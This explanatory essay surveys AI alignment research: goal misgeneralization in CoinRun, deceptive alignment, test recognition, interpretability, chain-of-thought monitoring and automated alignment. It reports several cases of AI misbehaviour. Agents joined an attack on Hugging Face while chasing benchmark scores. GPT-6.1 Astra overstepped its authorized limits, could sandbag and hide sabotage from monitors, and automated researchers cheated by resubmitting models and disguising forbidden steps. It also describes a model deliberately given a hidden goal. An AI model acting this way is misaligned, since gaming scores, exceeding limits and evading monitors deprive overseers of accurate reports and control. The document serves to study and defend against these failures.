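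The agent did pick up many coins that happened to lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the result on 50,000 new levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that just kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the agent's small advantage probably came from being better at staying alive. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

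Langosco and colleagues also looked for what the agent had learned in place of the coin. The agent had two parts, a critic that estimated future reward and an actor that chose the moves. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall. If the actor had been seeking what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall, but it went through all 114 times it got that far. So the critic had learned to value the wall rather than the coin, and the actor had learned to go right.

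This shows that reading a network's goal from its internals can mislead. An inspector could have found the critic, correctly worked out that it valued the wall, and still wrongly predicted what the agent would do. In the goal system Yudkowsky designed in 2001, the part that assigned value also determined the action, so an inspector who read that part would have known what the system would do.

In CoinRun itself, the fault is easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was far more likely to pursue the coin when they placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to train agents that pursued coins anywhere. This supports Christiano's 2018 reply to Yudkowsky that engineers can train on situations that separate the intended goal from the alternatives.

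But the engineers have to think of the rival goals first. The CoinRun researchers knew about "go right" because they had set up the confusion themselves. In another of their experiments, they trained an agent to seek a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nobody can call that right or wrong without knowing whether the trainers cared about color or shape, and nothing in the training distinguished the two.

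Armstrong and colleagues tried to get the agent to find the rival goals itself. Their program compared the old levels with 50 unrewarded new ones and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person could then choose the right goal by looking at one picture for each. With that single answer and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Like the "Knows What It Knows" learning that MIRI had studied, this method works only if the right goal is among the candidates. Armstrong and colleagues hoped it might develop into a full solution, but they had shown it working in only one game, and the algorithm was proprietary.

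It's also unclear whether the CoinRun agent has a goal at all. It may do no searching or planning and simply press "right" whenever nothing is in the way. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate the kind of inner search that Hubinger and colleagues described. The work does show that a system can learn to do the wrong thing competently even when its trainers reward exactly the right thing.

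### The comparison with natural selection

Yudkowsky expects the same failure in an AGI mainly because it has happened before. Natural selection consistently favored, over a very long time, people who left more descendants. It produced minds that want food, sex, friendship and status. For most of history those desires led to descendants, but with contraception, many people now satisfy them without having children.

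He stressed the timing. He roughly estimated that the rise of modern humans took 50,000 years, with farming arriving about 40,000 years in. Even farming didn't break the link between what people wanted and how many children they had. That link broke very late, during a burst of technology, so an observer who had tested humans at any earlier point would have reported no problem.

Hubinger and colleagues used the same comparison to explain their ideas and to show that such a thing can happen, but warned that it would not survive "intense scrutiny". They also noted that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets each weight directly. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits of information and a brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or about one bit for every 17,000 connections, so genes can't specify in any detail what a person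 will know or want.

Pope turned this difference into an objection in 2023. He argued that evolution is more like the researchers who choose a network's architecture and training method than like the training itself. Genes give a brain a way of learning and some built-in rewards, such as the taste of sugar. The person's values then form as they learn from those rewards over a lifetime. If that comparison is right, the relevant question is whether people come to value the things that reward them as they grow up, and to a large extent they do. Selection also couldn't have rewarded anyone for caring about genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the idea, whereas a language model has been trained on millions of documents that discuss honesty before anyone rewards it for being honest.

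Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this in "AGI Ruin", where he predicted that people would dismiss the comparison because evolution works through a narrower channel of information. He replied that evolution is the only observed case of an optimization process producing a general intelligence, and that it went wrong in just this way.

A single case can refute the claim that consistent selection for X always produces a mind that wants X, but it can't show how often the failure happens. It is also weaker evidence about gradient descent the more the selection process in that case differs from gradient descent. Pope's version is only partly reassuring too, because people do come to value what rewards them, but rarely in the way an overseer would choose. A child who gets sweets for tidying a bedroom may learn to love tidiness, or sweets, or having the room look tidy when a parent opens the door.

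### Knowing human values and pursuing them

Language models also changed the argument about what an AI could learn. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem of Friendly AI was communication, because no set of examples could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". GPT-4, which learned from ordinary text, can usually identify whether an action is cruel or dishonest, even if nobody has described that action before.

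In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that people now had a fairly accurate account of human values in a form they could use, long before anyone had built a superintelligence. They could give a model a plan and ask what was wrong with it. Barnett thought MIRI's leaders should acknowledge this as good news. He said he wasn't claiming that MIRI had thought AIs wouldn't understand human values, since everyone agreed that a superintelligence would.

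A designed AGI would have needed such an account too. *Creating Friendly AI* gave the supergoal a definite place in the system, but Yudkowsky expected to fill it with whatever the programmers managed to type and explain. His later proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, described what to put there, but nobody could turn the description into code. The makers of a transparent AGI could have known exactly where its goal was stored without having an adequate goal to put there. Engineers today have the opposite problem, which isn't obviously worse.

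Yudkowsky's defenders answered that an AI can know what people value without pursuing it. Swindlers, for example, often understand honesty very well. Yudkowsky had made this point himself in a 2008 reply to Shane Legg, where he wrote that an unfriendly AI would model people's moral reasoning accurately because it needed to predict and manipulate them. It would learn what makes people approve, including flattery and deception as well as good deeds. Both sides can quote what he wrote that year, because he expected an AI to learn what people approve of but doubted that examples could teach it what they ought to approve of.

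Barnett had already conceded that knowing human values differs from caring about them. The stronger reply to him is that a good description of those values may still fail when a planner searches a very large number of plans. Suppose a model wrongly rates one plan in a million as excellent when it is terrible. A planner that considers ten plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering such a mistake. A planner that searches a billion plans will encounter about a thousand, and because it picks the plan with the highest rating, it may well choose one of them. A description of human values that works well for a chatbot could therefore be dangerous as the goal of a superintelligence.

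People could instead ask for something much narrower than all of human values, such as an assistant that is helpful, cautious and easy to correct, and use it to check the work of the next one. This is close to Christiano's plan, and it looks more practical now that models understand words like "cautious". Barnett's evidence therefore removes one obstacle that the early researchers took very seriously. But the assistant still has to act on its understanding in situations unlike those in its training, which is where the CoinRun agent failed.

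### Whether the argument ever needed deep learning

Some critics find it suspicious that the warnings came before deep learning. People worried in the 19th century that machines would replace them, and Yudkowsky was writing about lethal AI years before AlexNet. One critic argued on LessWrong in 2025 that if the conclusion is older than the technology, technical facts about the technology can't be the real reason for believing it. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares's book limits its prediction to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", which suggests that the techniques matter a great deal.

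Others replied that a person can reasonably believe a flood warning without knowing hydrodynamics. They also said that deep learning had mainly changed how soon they expected AGI, and that people are less likely to solve the problem if they have less time.

The dispute involves two beliefs, and only the second depends on how people build the AI. The first is that a very capable AI with the wrong goal would be a disaster, since almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The second is that its makers will give it the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's early plan relied on a design that the makers understood, and deep learning removed the design.

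The danger of an AGI with a wrong goal never depended on deep learning, but the claim that an AGI would almost certainly have a wrong goal does, at least in part. Anyone who is more pessimistic because networks are opaque should also be willing to become less pessimistic in light of favorable facts about them, such as how easily they learn human concepts.

### Models that recognize tests

Testing would settle many of these questions if a model behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere, but Hubinger and colleagues described how it might not. A network with the wrong goal might understand that its trainers would change it if it acted on that goal. It would then do what they rewarded throughout training and appear well-behaved in tests. The researchers called this deceptive alignment and considered it one of the most dangerous possibilities.

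Such a network would have to be able to tell tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed leading models records of conversations and tasks from both and asked them to identify the tests. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

Good test results are less informative when a model can recognize tests. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it believes the situation is real. In 1,000 tests, it will mistake 100 for real situations and misbehave in about one of them. Its makers will estimate the rate of misbehavior at 0.1%, when the rate in actual use is ten times higher. If it recognized every test, they would see no misbehavior. Recognizing tests still isn't evidence of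 a hidden goal, just as it isn't in students who recognize exams.

Inspection has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky pointed out in "AGI Ruin" that training a network until a detector finds no bad thoughts partly improves the network's thoughts and partly trains it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

The most detailed evidence about what models do outside the tests comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the benchmark would score them.

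The attack supports Yudkowsky's side on the point most important to the argument with Barnett, because at least one agent recognized that its makers wanted something else and went ahead anyway. The motive METR describes also resembles the CoinRun agent's mistake. In training, solving a task and getting a high score nearly always go together, so a system can learn to pursue the score.

The attack is weaker evidence for the kind of hidden, lasting goal that Hubinger and colleagues feared. The agents left their reasoning where investigators could read it, which a careful deceiver would have avoided. Their interest in the scorer may also have come from badly designed rewards. That would be a failure of outer alignment, which engineers might fix by scoring tasks differently.

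In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests. The tests worked well enough to stop a release, which counts against the most pessimistic view, that developers will learn nothing from tests. But OpenAI could see the problem because the model overstepped its limits during the tests, and a model that kept to its limits only while being checked would have passed them.

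Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month and judged its risk to be "low". That may well be correct. A model can be low-risk because it has good goals, because it can't do much harm, or because its overseers would catch it in time. Only the first reason requires knowing what the model is trying to do. Yudkowsky himself put the danger from ChatGPT at zero in 2023 because he thought it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong. As models become more capable, a low rating has to depend less on their limits and more on their goals, which their developers are least able to check.

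## Research on systems nobody designed, 2020 to 2026

Under the old plan, the makers of an AGI would have known its goals because they had written them, but the makers of a trained network have to discover its goals after training. Anthropic's researchers write in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that the strategies a language model learns "arrive inscrutable to us". Some researchers try to explain a network from its weights and activity. Others read the reasoning it writes down, or train it further to change its behavior without first explaining that behavior.

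### From units to features

In 2020, Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and his colleagues at OpenAI examined a network that recognizes photographs. They found a unit that responds to cars and looked at the weights leading into it. Its strongest inputs came from units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies, and the weights favored windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. They called a group of units connected in this way a circuit. An auditor could follow this circuit almost as easily as a decision tree.

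Most units are harder to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. This is probably because a network has more concepts to represent than it has units, so it spreads each concept over several of them. Researchers call this superposition.

A network with four units can represent six concepts if it uses a different pair of units for each. Units 1 and 2 might stand for dogs, 1 and 3 for tax law, and 1 and 4 for French. Someone observing only unit 1 couldn't tell which of the three was present. The arrangement works only when few concepts are present at once. If units 3 and 4 stand for chess and units 2 and 4 for music, a text about dogs and chess activates the same four units as a text about tax law and music. But most texts involve few of the concepts a network represents, and 100 units provide 4,950 pairs.

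A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first to separate the concepts again. It turns that activity into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then uses the list to approximate the original activity. Training penalizes it for approximating badly and for using many features at once. In the four-unit network, it could rebuild activity in units 1 and 2 from one feature for the pair, or from a separate feature for each unit. If every active feature adds 0.1 to the penalty, the first solution adds 0.1 and the second 0.2, so training favors the feature for the pair, which means "dogs".

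People then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. McDermott's warning from 1976 applies to these labels, since a researcher who labels a feature "honesty" can fool herself as easily as a programmer who labels a loop UNDERSTAND. She can test this by changing the feature and checking whether the model's output changes as she would expect from the label.

### Tracing a single answer

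Sparse autoencoders find concepts but don't show how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a relative called a transcoder, which learns to imitate part of the network's calculation. It receives the same input as that part and tries to produce the same output using only a few active features. Their method has six steps:

1. Train transcoders to stand in for parts of the network throughout its layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, they used 30 million features.
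2. Run one prompt, and add corrections wherever the substitute differs from the real model, so that both give the same output.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the features and connections that hardly affect the answer.
5. Group the remaining features by meaning.
6. Change some of these groups in the real model, and check that its output changes as expected.

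The third step calculates each contribution by multiplying the first feature's activity by the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1. The resulting map is called an attribution graph, and a short prompt can produce one with millions of connections. The fourth step usually removes nine in ten features and loses about a fifth of the behavior the graph explained, but what remains often still has tens of thousands of connections.

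In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their graph of the connections between features also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route. According to *ADAG* (2026), which automates the labeling and grouping of features in such graphs, other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company.

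### How a model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds two-digit numbers correctly, although nobody programmed it to. Lindsey and colleagues found that it computes 36 + 59 by two routes at the same time. One route estimates the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits. The model has in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. It answers "95", the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

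When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". This is the method taught in schools, but they found no sign that the model had used it. They think the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately, so its explanations didn't have to match its method.

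The feature for 6 + 9 was active in unexpected contexts, such as when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

This is real progress in understanding how a network works. Someone who knows the circuit can predict what will happen if she alters part of it, though she would be unlikely to guess that the network also uses it to date journal articles. But the graph doesn't show why training produced this method instead of the one taught in schools.

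Most of what the model does remains unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published examples that had worked, and believe even these reveal only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their graphs show what a model does with information after moving it from one word to another, but not why it moved it.

Lindsey and colleagues caution against relying on the method for safety audits, because it may well miss the calculation that matters. A clean result would then be weak evidence that a model is safe. As a hypothetical example, if 100 of 1,000 models were dangerous and an inspection caught a quarter of those with no false alarms, 75 dangerous models would remain among the 975 that passed. Passing would lower the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 7.7%.

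### Looking for a goal

The same researchers examined a model that Anthropic had deliberately given a hidden goal. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. Anthropic taught the language model to exploit flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. It answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup.

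Features representing these flaws were active in every conversation, including those on unrelated subjects. After a list of law schools, for instance, the model advised the user in 42% of 50 attempts to call the emergency services about any crime, and in 56% to vote. When the researchers suppressed the features, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

This comes close to finding a goal inside a trained network and switching it off, but the goal was less contained than the supergoal in Yudkowsky's 2001 design. Suppressing the features changed the soup answer to "vegetables", but most of the push towards chocolate didn't pass through those features. Training seems to have created a general tendency to exploit the flaws and a separate tendency to recommend chocolate. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, which auditors of an ordinary model wouldn't.

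In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a method that doesn't require auditors to name the goal in advance, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change in a model's internal activity affects its tendency to produce each word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts because the same activity has different effects in different contexts. A representation of France might lead to "euro" in a question about currencies and "Paris" in one about capitals, but its most consistent effect across many texts is to make the model more likely to mention France. Applied to new activity, the method ranks words by how much that activity tends to raise the model's likelihood of producing them.

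When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers, but the list of words included "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". For the model with the hidden goal, the list included "reward" and "bias". For another model, which researchers had trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick".

The list may help researchers test models that recognize when they are being tested. During some safety tests it contained "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing the representations behind those words could bring out harmful behavior that the model had otherwise concealed. When researchers suppressed all representations of this kind, a model still wrote fluently but struggled with complicated reasoning. If this holds generally, a model would need to use a part of its network that people can partly read in order to form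 a complicated plan.

But the method is approximate, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. Most of the model's features lie outside the part the method reads. The absence of "trick" from the list is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and would be weaker still if a company trained the model until the word stopped appearing.

### Partial or complete explanations

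In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped treating a complete explanation of a model as its main aim. Its leader, Neel Nanda, said in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He didn't expect anyone to understand enough of the messy details to give the guarantees some people wanted. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him that July, summarized the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

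That could still be very useful. By these figures, an overseer would notice a given concept about 81% of the time. If misses were independent, the overseer would miss all five suspicious concepts in a harmful plan only about once in 4,000 cases. They might not be independent, since whatever hides one part of a plan could hide the rest.

At the end of the year the team described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It advised researchers to choose a task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. Simple methods include asking the model questions, reading its written reasoning, and adding a pattern to its internal activity or subtracting one. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gave the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognized tests,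 where a simple change to the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

Critics replied that this approach would favor useful tricks over understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argued that researchers who try to explain a network do extra work but are judged by the same score as people who treat it as a black box, so the methods that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they explain anything. A commenter on DeepMind's post defended open-ended research more broadly, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before developing them. Soares had defended MIRI's slow progress in much the same way. The comparison is reasonable, but people remember Newton because his research worked, and DeepMind's approach at least lets a team find out early if its research isn't working.

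Some researchers are still looking for fuller explanations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), published in October, divides a small language model's weights, rather than its activity, into components. In one example, taken from a five-word sentence, the model gives "her" a 59% probability of following "The princess lost". Six components are enough to make "her" likely, and they form a small graph with two simple paths from the input to the answer. But this graph leaves out the components that stop the model from predicting something else. A fuller explanation of even this one common word needs a much larger graph.

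### Reading what a model writes

Language models can also produce their reasoning in English. In November 2021 MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project to test whether training could make a model show its thoughts as it worked. MIRI wanted people to write long text adventures and explain their thinking behind each step. For example, a writer might note that a dragon has to stay asleep because the player needs its key later. A model trained on these stories would write its own notes before continuing a story, and people could read or edit them. MIRI offered $200,000 for the first examples and another $1 million for a large collection.

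AI companies soon had a commercial reason to make models write out their reasoning, because models solve harder problems that way. A reasoning model writes each step as text, then uses that text as input for the next step. This text is called the chain of thought, and Kahn (2026) compares it to a scratch pad in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*.

A model's written reasoning is part of the computation when the model needs it to reach the answer. If a network has 100 layers and can do at most one step per layer, it can't solve a problem that takes 1,000 sequential steps in a single pass, so it has to write something down along the way. An easier problem may fit in one pass, and then the written reasoning can be as misleading as the explanation of 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which Claude worked backward from a target answer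 and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it.

In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations published a joint paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring a new but "fragile" opportunity. They warned that companies could lose it. Models rewarded only for correct answers might drift away from readable English, and models rewarded for reasoning that looks good might learn to write whatever their overseers like. New kinds of network might also do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

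OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of the co-authors, as Gizmodo noted in *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI later found some reassurance in a test called CoT-Control, in which reasoning models had difficulty controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in ordinary-looking text.

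OpenAI also judged Astra to be better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often for serious misbehavior. This shows that Astra misbehaved about half as often only if the monitors caught the same share of misbehavior in both models. If Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitors caught 80, while Astra misbehaved in 80 and they caught 40, the number of flags would halve but misbehavior would fall by only a fifth. But the monitors also see a model's actions, which are harder to disguise than its reasoning, and Astra did better in other tests of whether it stayed within its authorized limits. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought.

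The dispute over Astra's design concerns the third danger in the 2025 paper. Kahn explains that part of the network is a "looped transformer", which passes its output through the same few layers several times before producing any text. Ten passes through four layers amount to 40 layers of calculation, and the intermediate results are numbers that people can't read. Such networks can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so companies have a strong incentive to use them.

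Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable, and that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to the design. Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set, because competitors might go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. MIRI's planned substitute for gradient descent would have faced the same competitive pressure. Investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face less than two months before Astra's release.

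### Training on approval and on principles

Companies give a model its goals mainly by training it on people's judgments, not by using any of this research. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated the method in 2017 by teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched about 900 pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each, without anyone writing a definition of a backflip.

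For a language model, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the better ones higher scores. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that people choose A is 73%. If people actually choose A nine times in ten, gradient descent widens the gap between the scores to about 2.2, where the formula gives 90%. The company then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

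Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness also applies to reward models. The comparisons used to train them show which answers people preferred but not why. A model trained with that reward may therefore learn either to be truthful or to tell people what they want to hear, since both often earn the same score.

Companies have also written down the principles they want a model to follow. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model answers a question, criticizes its answer in light of a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers, then has a model use the principles to compare pairs of answers, so people don't have to judge each pair. OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec.

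These documents resemble the old plan less than they appear to. In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, the AI would consult its description of Friendliness whenever it made a choice, so changing the description would change the AI. When a company changes a sentence in its principles today, the model stays the same until the company trains it again, and the company must then test whether the model's behavior has changed.

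Gurnee and colleagues have begun to test whether such principles affect a model's internal reasoning. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behavior in the task improved even when nobody interrupted, although they hadn't trained that behavior. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared among those the model was ready to output, and suppressing the representations behind them undid most of the improvement. So the principles had become part of the model's decision-making in those situations. The experiment doesn't establish that they would outweigh its other motives in a situation unlike any in its training.

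### Ten failures and an automated researcher

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported on letting AI do this kind of correction. Teams of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten common failures in small open models, one at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the score to choose its next attempt. A team could continue for up to 48 hours. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities didn't count.

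Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. If a model starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.85, it has closed 0.45 of a possible 0.6, or 75%. They combined the results of several tests by multiplying them and taking a root, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another got 30%, not 50%. A method that failed to improve one of the tests got nothing. The best methods achieved these results:

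| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group influence what it writes | 60% |
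| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the failures had different tests and the agents worked on different models. But for all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a test hidden from the agents, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents used only one test during the search, they didn't find a fix that generalized.

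Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents because they could learn from their results, while the people could not revise their ideas after submitting them. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

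Some agents tried to exploit that luck. A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a better score. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. None of this cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might do better.

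In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat less capable model, worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%. Meta, by contrast, used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train its Llama 2 chat model. But the unfinished version of Opus 4.8 had already had some alignment training, and the experiment measured only the same ten failures.

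These methods make a model's behavior more predictable in situations similar to the tests, without anyone having to read its goals or explain why the training works. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods can't be used against a failure until someone has a test that detects it. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) consider research questions that have no such test, including whether an AI is safe overall. They expect both people and agents to make unnoticed mistakes on these questions. Agents trained in the same way may also make the same mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each have an even chance of missing an error, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they will all miss it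 half the time. Christiano's plan to check a long proposal with 100 copies of an assistant has the same weakness, because more copies would help only if they made different mistakes.

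## New attempts to build AI that is understood by design, 2023 to 2026

Interpretability starts from a finished network, and alignment training from one that already has abilities. From 2023, several groups returned to the older aim of building AI that its makers understand from the start. They all kept some trained networks and did not plan to write a whole mind by hand, but they disagreed about which part people should design.

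### Assembling an AI from small parts

The London AI company Conjecture made the earliest of these proposals, *Cognitive Emulation*, in February 2023. It rejected powerful "Magical" systems trained end to end, and wanted systems that reasoned in steps people could follow and whose abilities people could limit in advance. Conjecture thought this would be much easier than aligning an AGI directly. According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, a successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

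Conjecture's website describes training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly as components. Suppose a company automates its expense claims with a language model that reads the amount on each receipt and a line of ordinary code that blocks payments over $200. The model might misread $20 as $120, but the company knows, without understanding how the model reads, that no misreading can cost it more than $200 per claim.

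Setting such a limit is much harder when the component designs an experiment or writes software. Reasoning in human-like steps doesn't solve the problem either, because the steps a model writes down may not be the ones it uses, as happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers. Conjecture withheld most technical details to avoid helping companies that were racing to build AGI, so outsiders couldn't tell how it would deal with this problem.

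One reader of Conjecture's announcement objected that the plan had little connection to other safety research and would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Another thought the gamble was reasonable, since nobody knew how to align AI. In August 2026 Conjecture was still promoting the approach on its website, as a way to automate real workflows and then move on to harder ones.

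In April 2024, Segerie and Gédéon's *Constructability* went further and proposed that language models should write AI systems as plain code. The language models would still be trained networks, but people could read the programs they wrote. Segerie and Gédéon presented a prototype and called their reasoning speculative. In the long run, they imagined people guiding a future GPT-5 through many rounds of replacing parts of a language model with code. They thought this could produce a hybrid of code and network about as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but were less sure about reaching GPT-3. *Constructability* suggests that the method could replace deep learning altogether if it needed less data.

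Language models have since become much better programmers. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research program on verified software, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour could check that toolkit in 80 hours. If an AGI took ten million lines, the same reviewer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Systems with 100,000 rules had already raised doubts about whether a person could check them, and those doubts grow as models write code faster.

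Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, doubts that the code would be good enough. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the tasks machine learning does best. Some trained networks would therefore remain, and people would still have to deal with their risks. He seems to be right for now, since Segerie and Gédéon's hybrids would be far weaker than the model they came from.

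### A gatekeeper for an opaque AI

Another approach keeps the trained network but requires understanding the situation it acts in and checking each action before it happens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such methods. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Steve Omohundro, whom Yudkowsky had asked in 2021 what theorem he wanted to prove about an AI's safety. The paper gives that theorem a general form: according to a stated model of the world, the AI will meet a stated safety requirement, or will break it with at most a stated probability.

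Suppose a neural network controls a refrigerator of vaccines, and decides once an hour whether to run the cooler. The method needs three things besides the network:

- A safety specification: the temperature must stay between 2°C and 8°C.
- A world model: in the next hour, the temperature will fall by 1 to 2 degrees with the cooler on, or rise by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees with it off. These are ranges because nobody knows how often someone will open the door.
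- A verifier: a program that approves a decision only if every temperature the world model allows would meet the specification.

If the network selects running the cooler at 3.5°C, the temperature could drop to 1.5°C, so the verifier blocks the action and leaves the cooler off. Running the cooler is safe at 4°C or above, because 4 − 2 = 2. Leaving it off is safe at 6.5°C or below, because 6.5 + 1.5 = 8. Every temperature between 2°C and 8°C meets at least one of these conditions, so the verifier always has a safe action available. If the refrigerator starts within this range, it will stay there for as long as the world model is right. Between 4°C and 6.5°C both actions are safe, so the network can select either one, for instance to save electricity.

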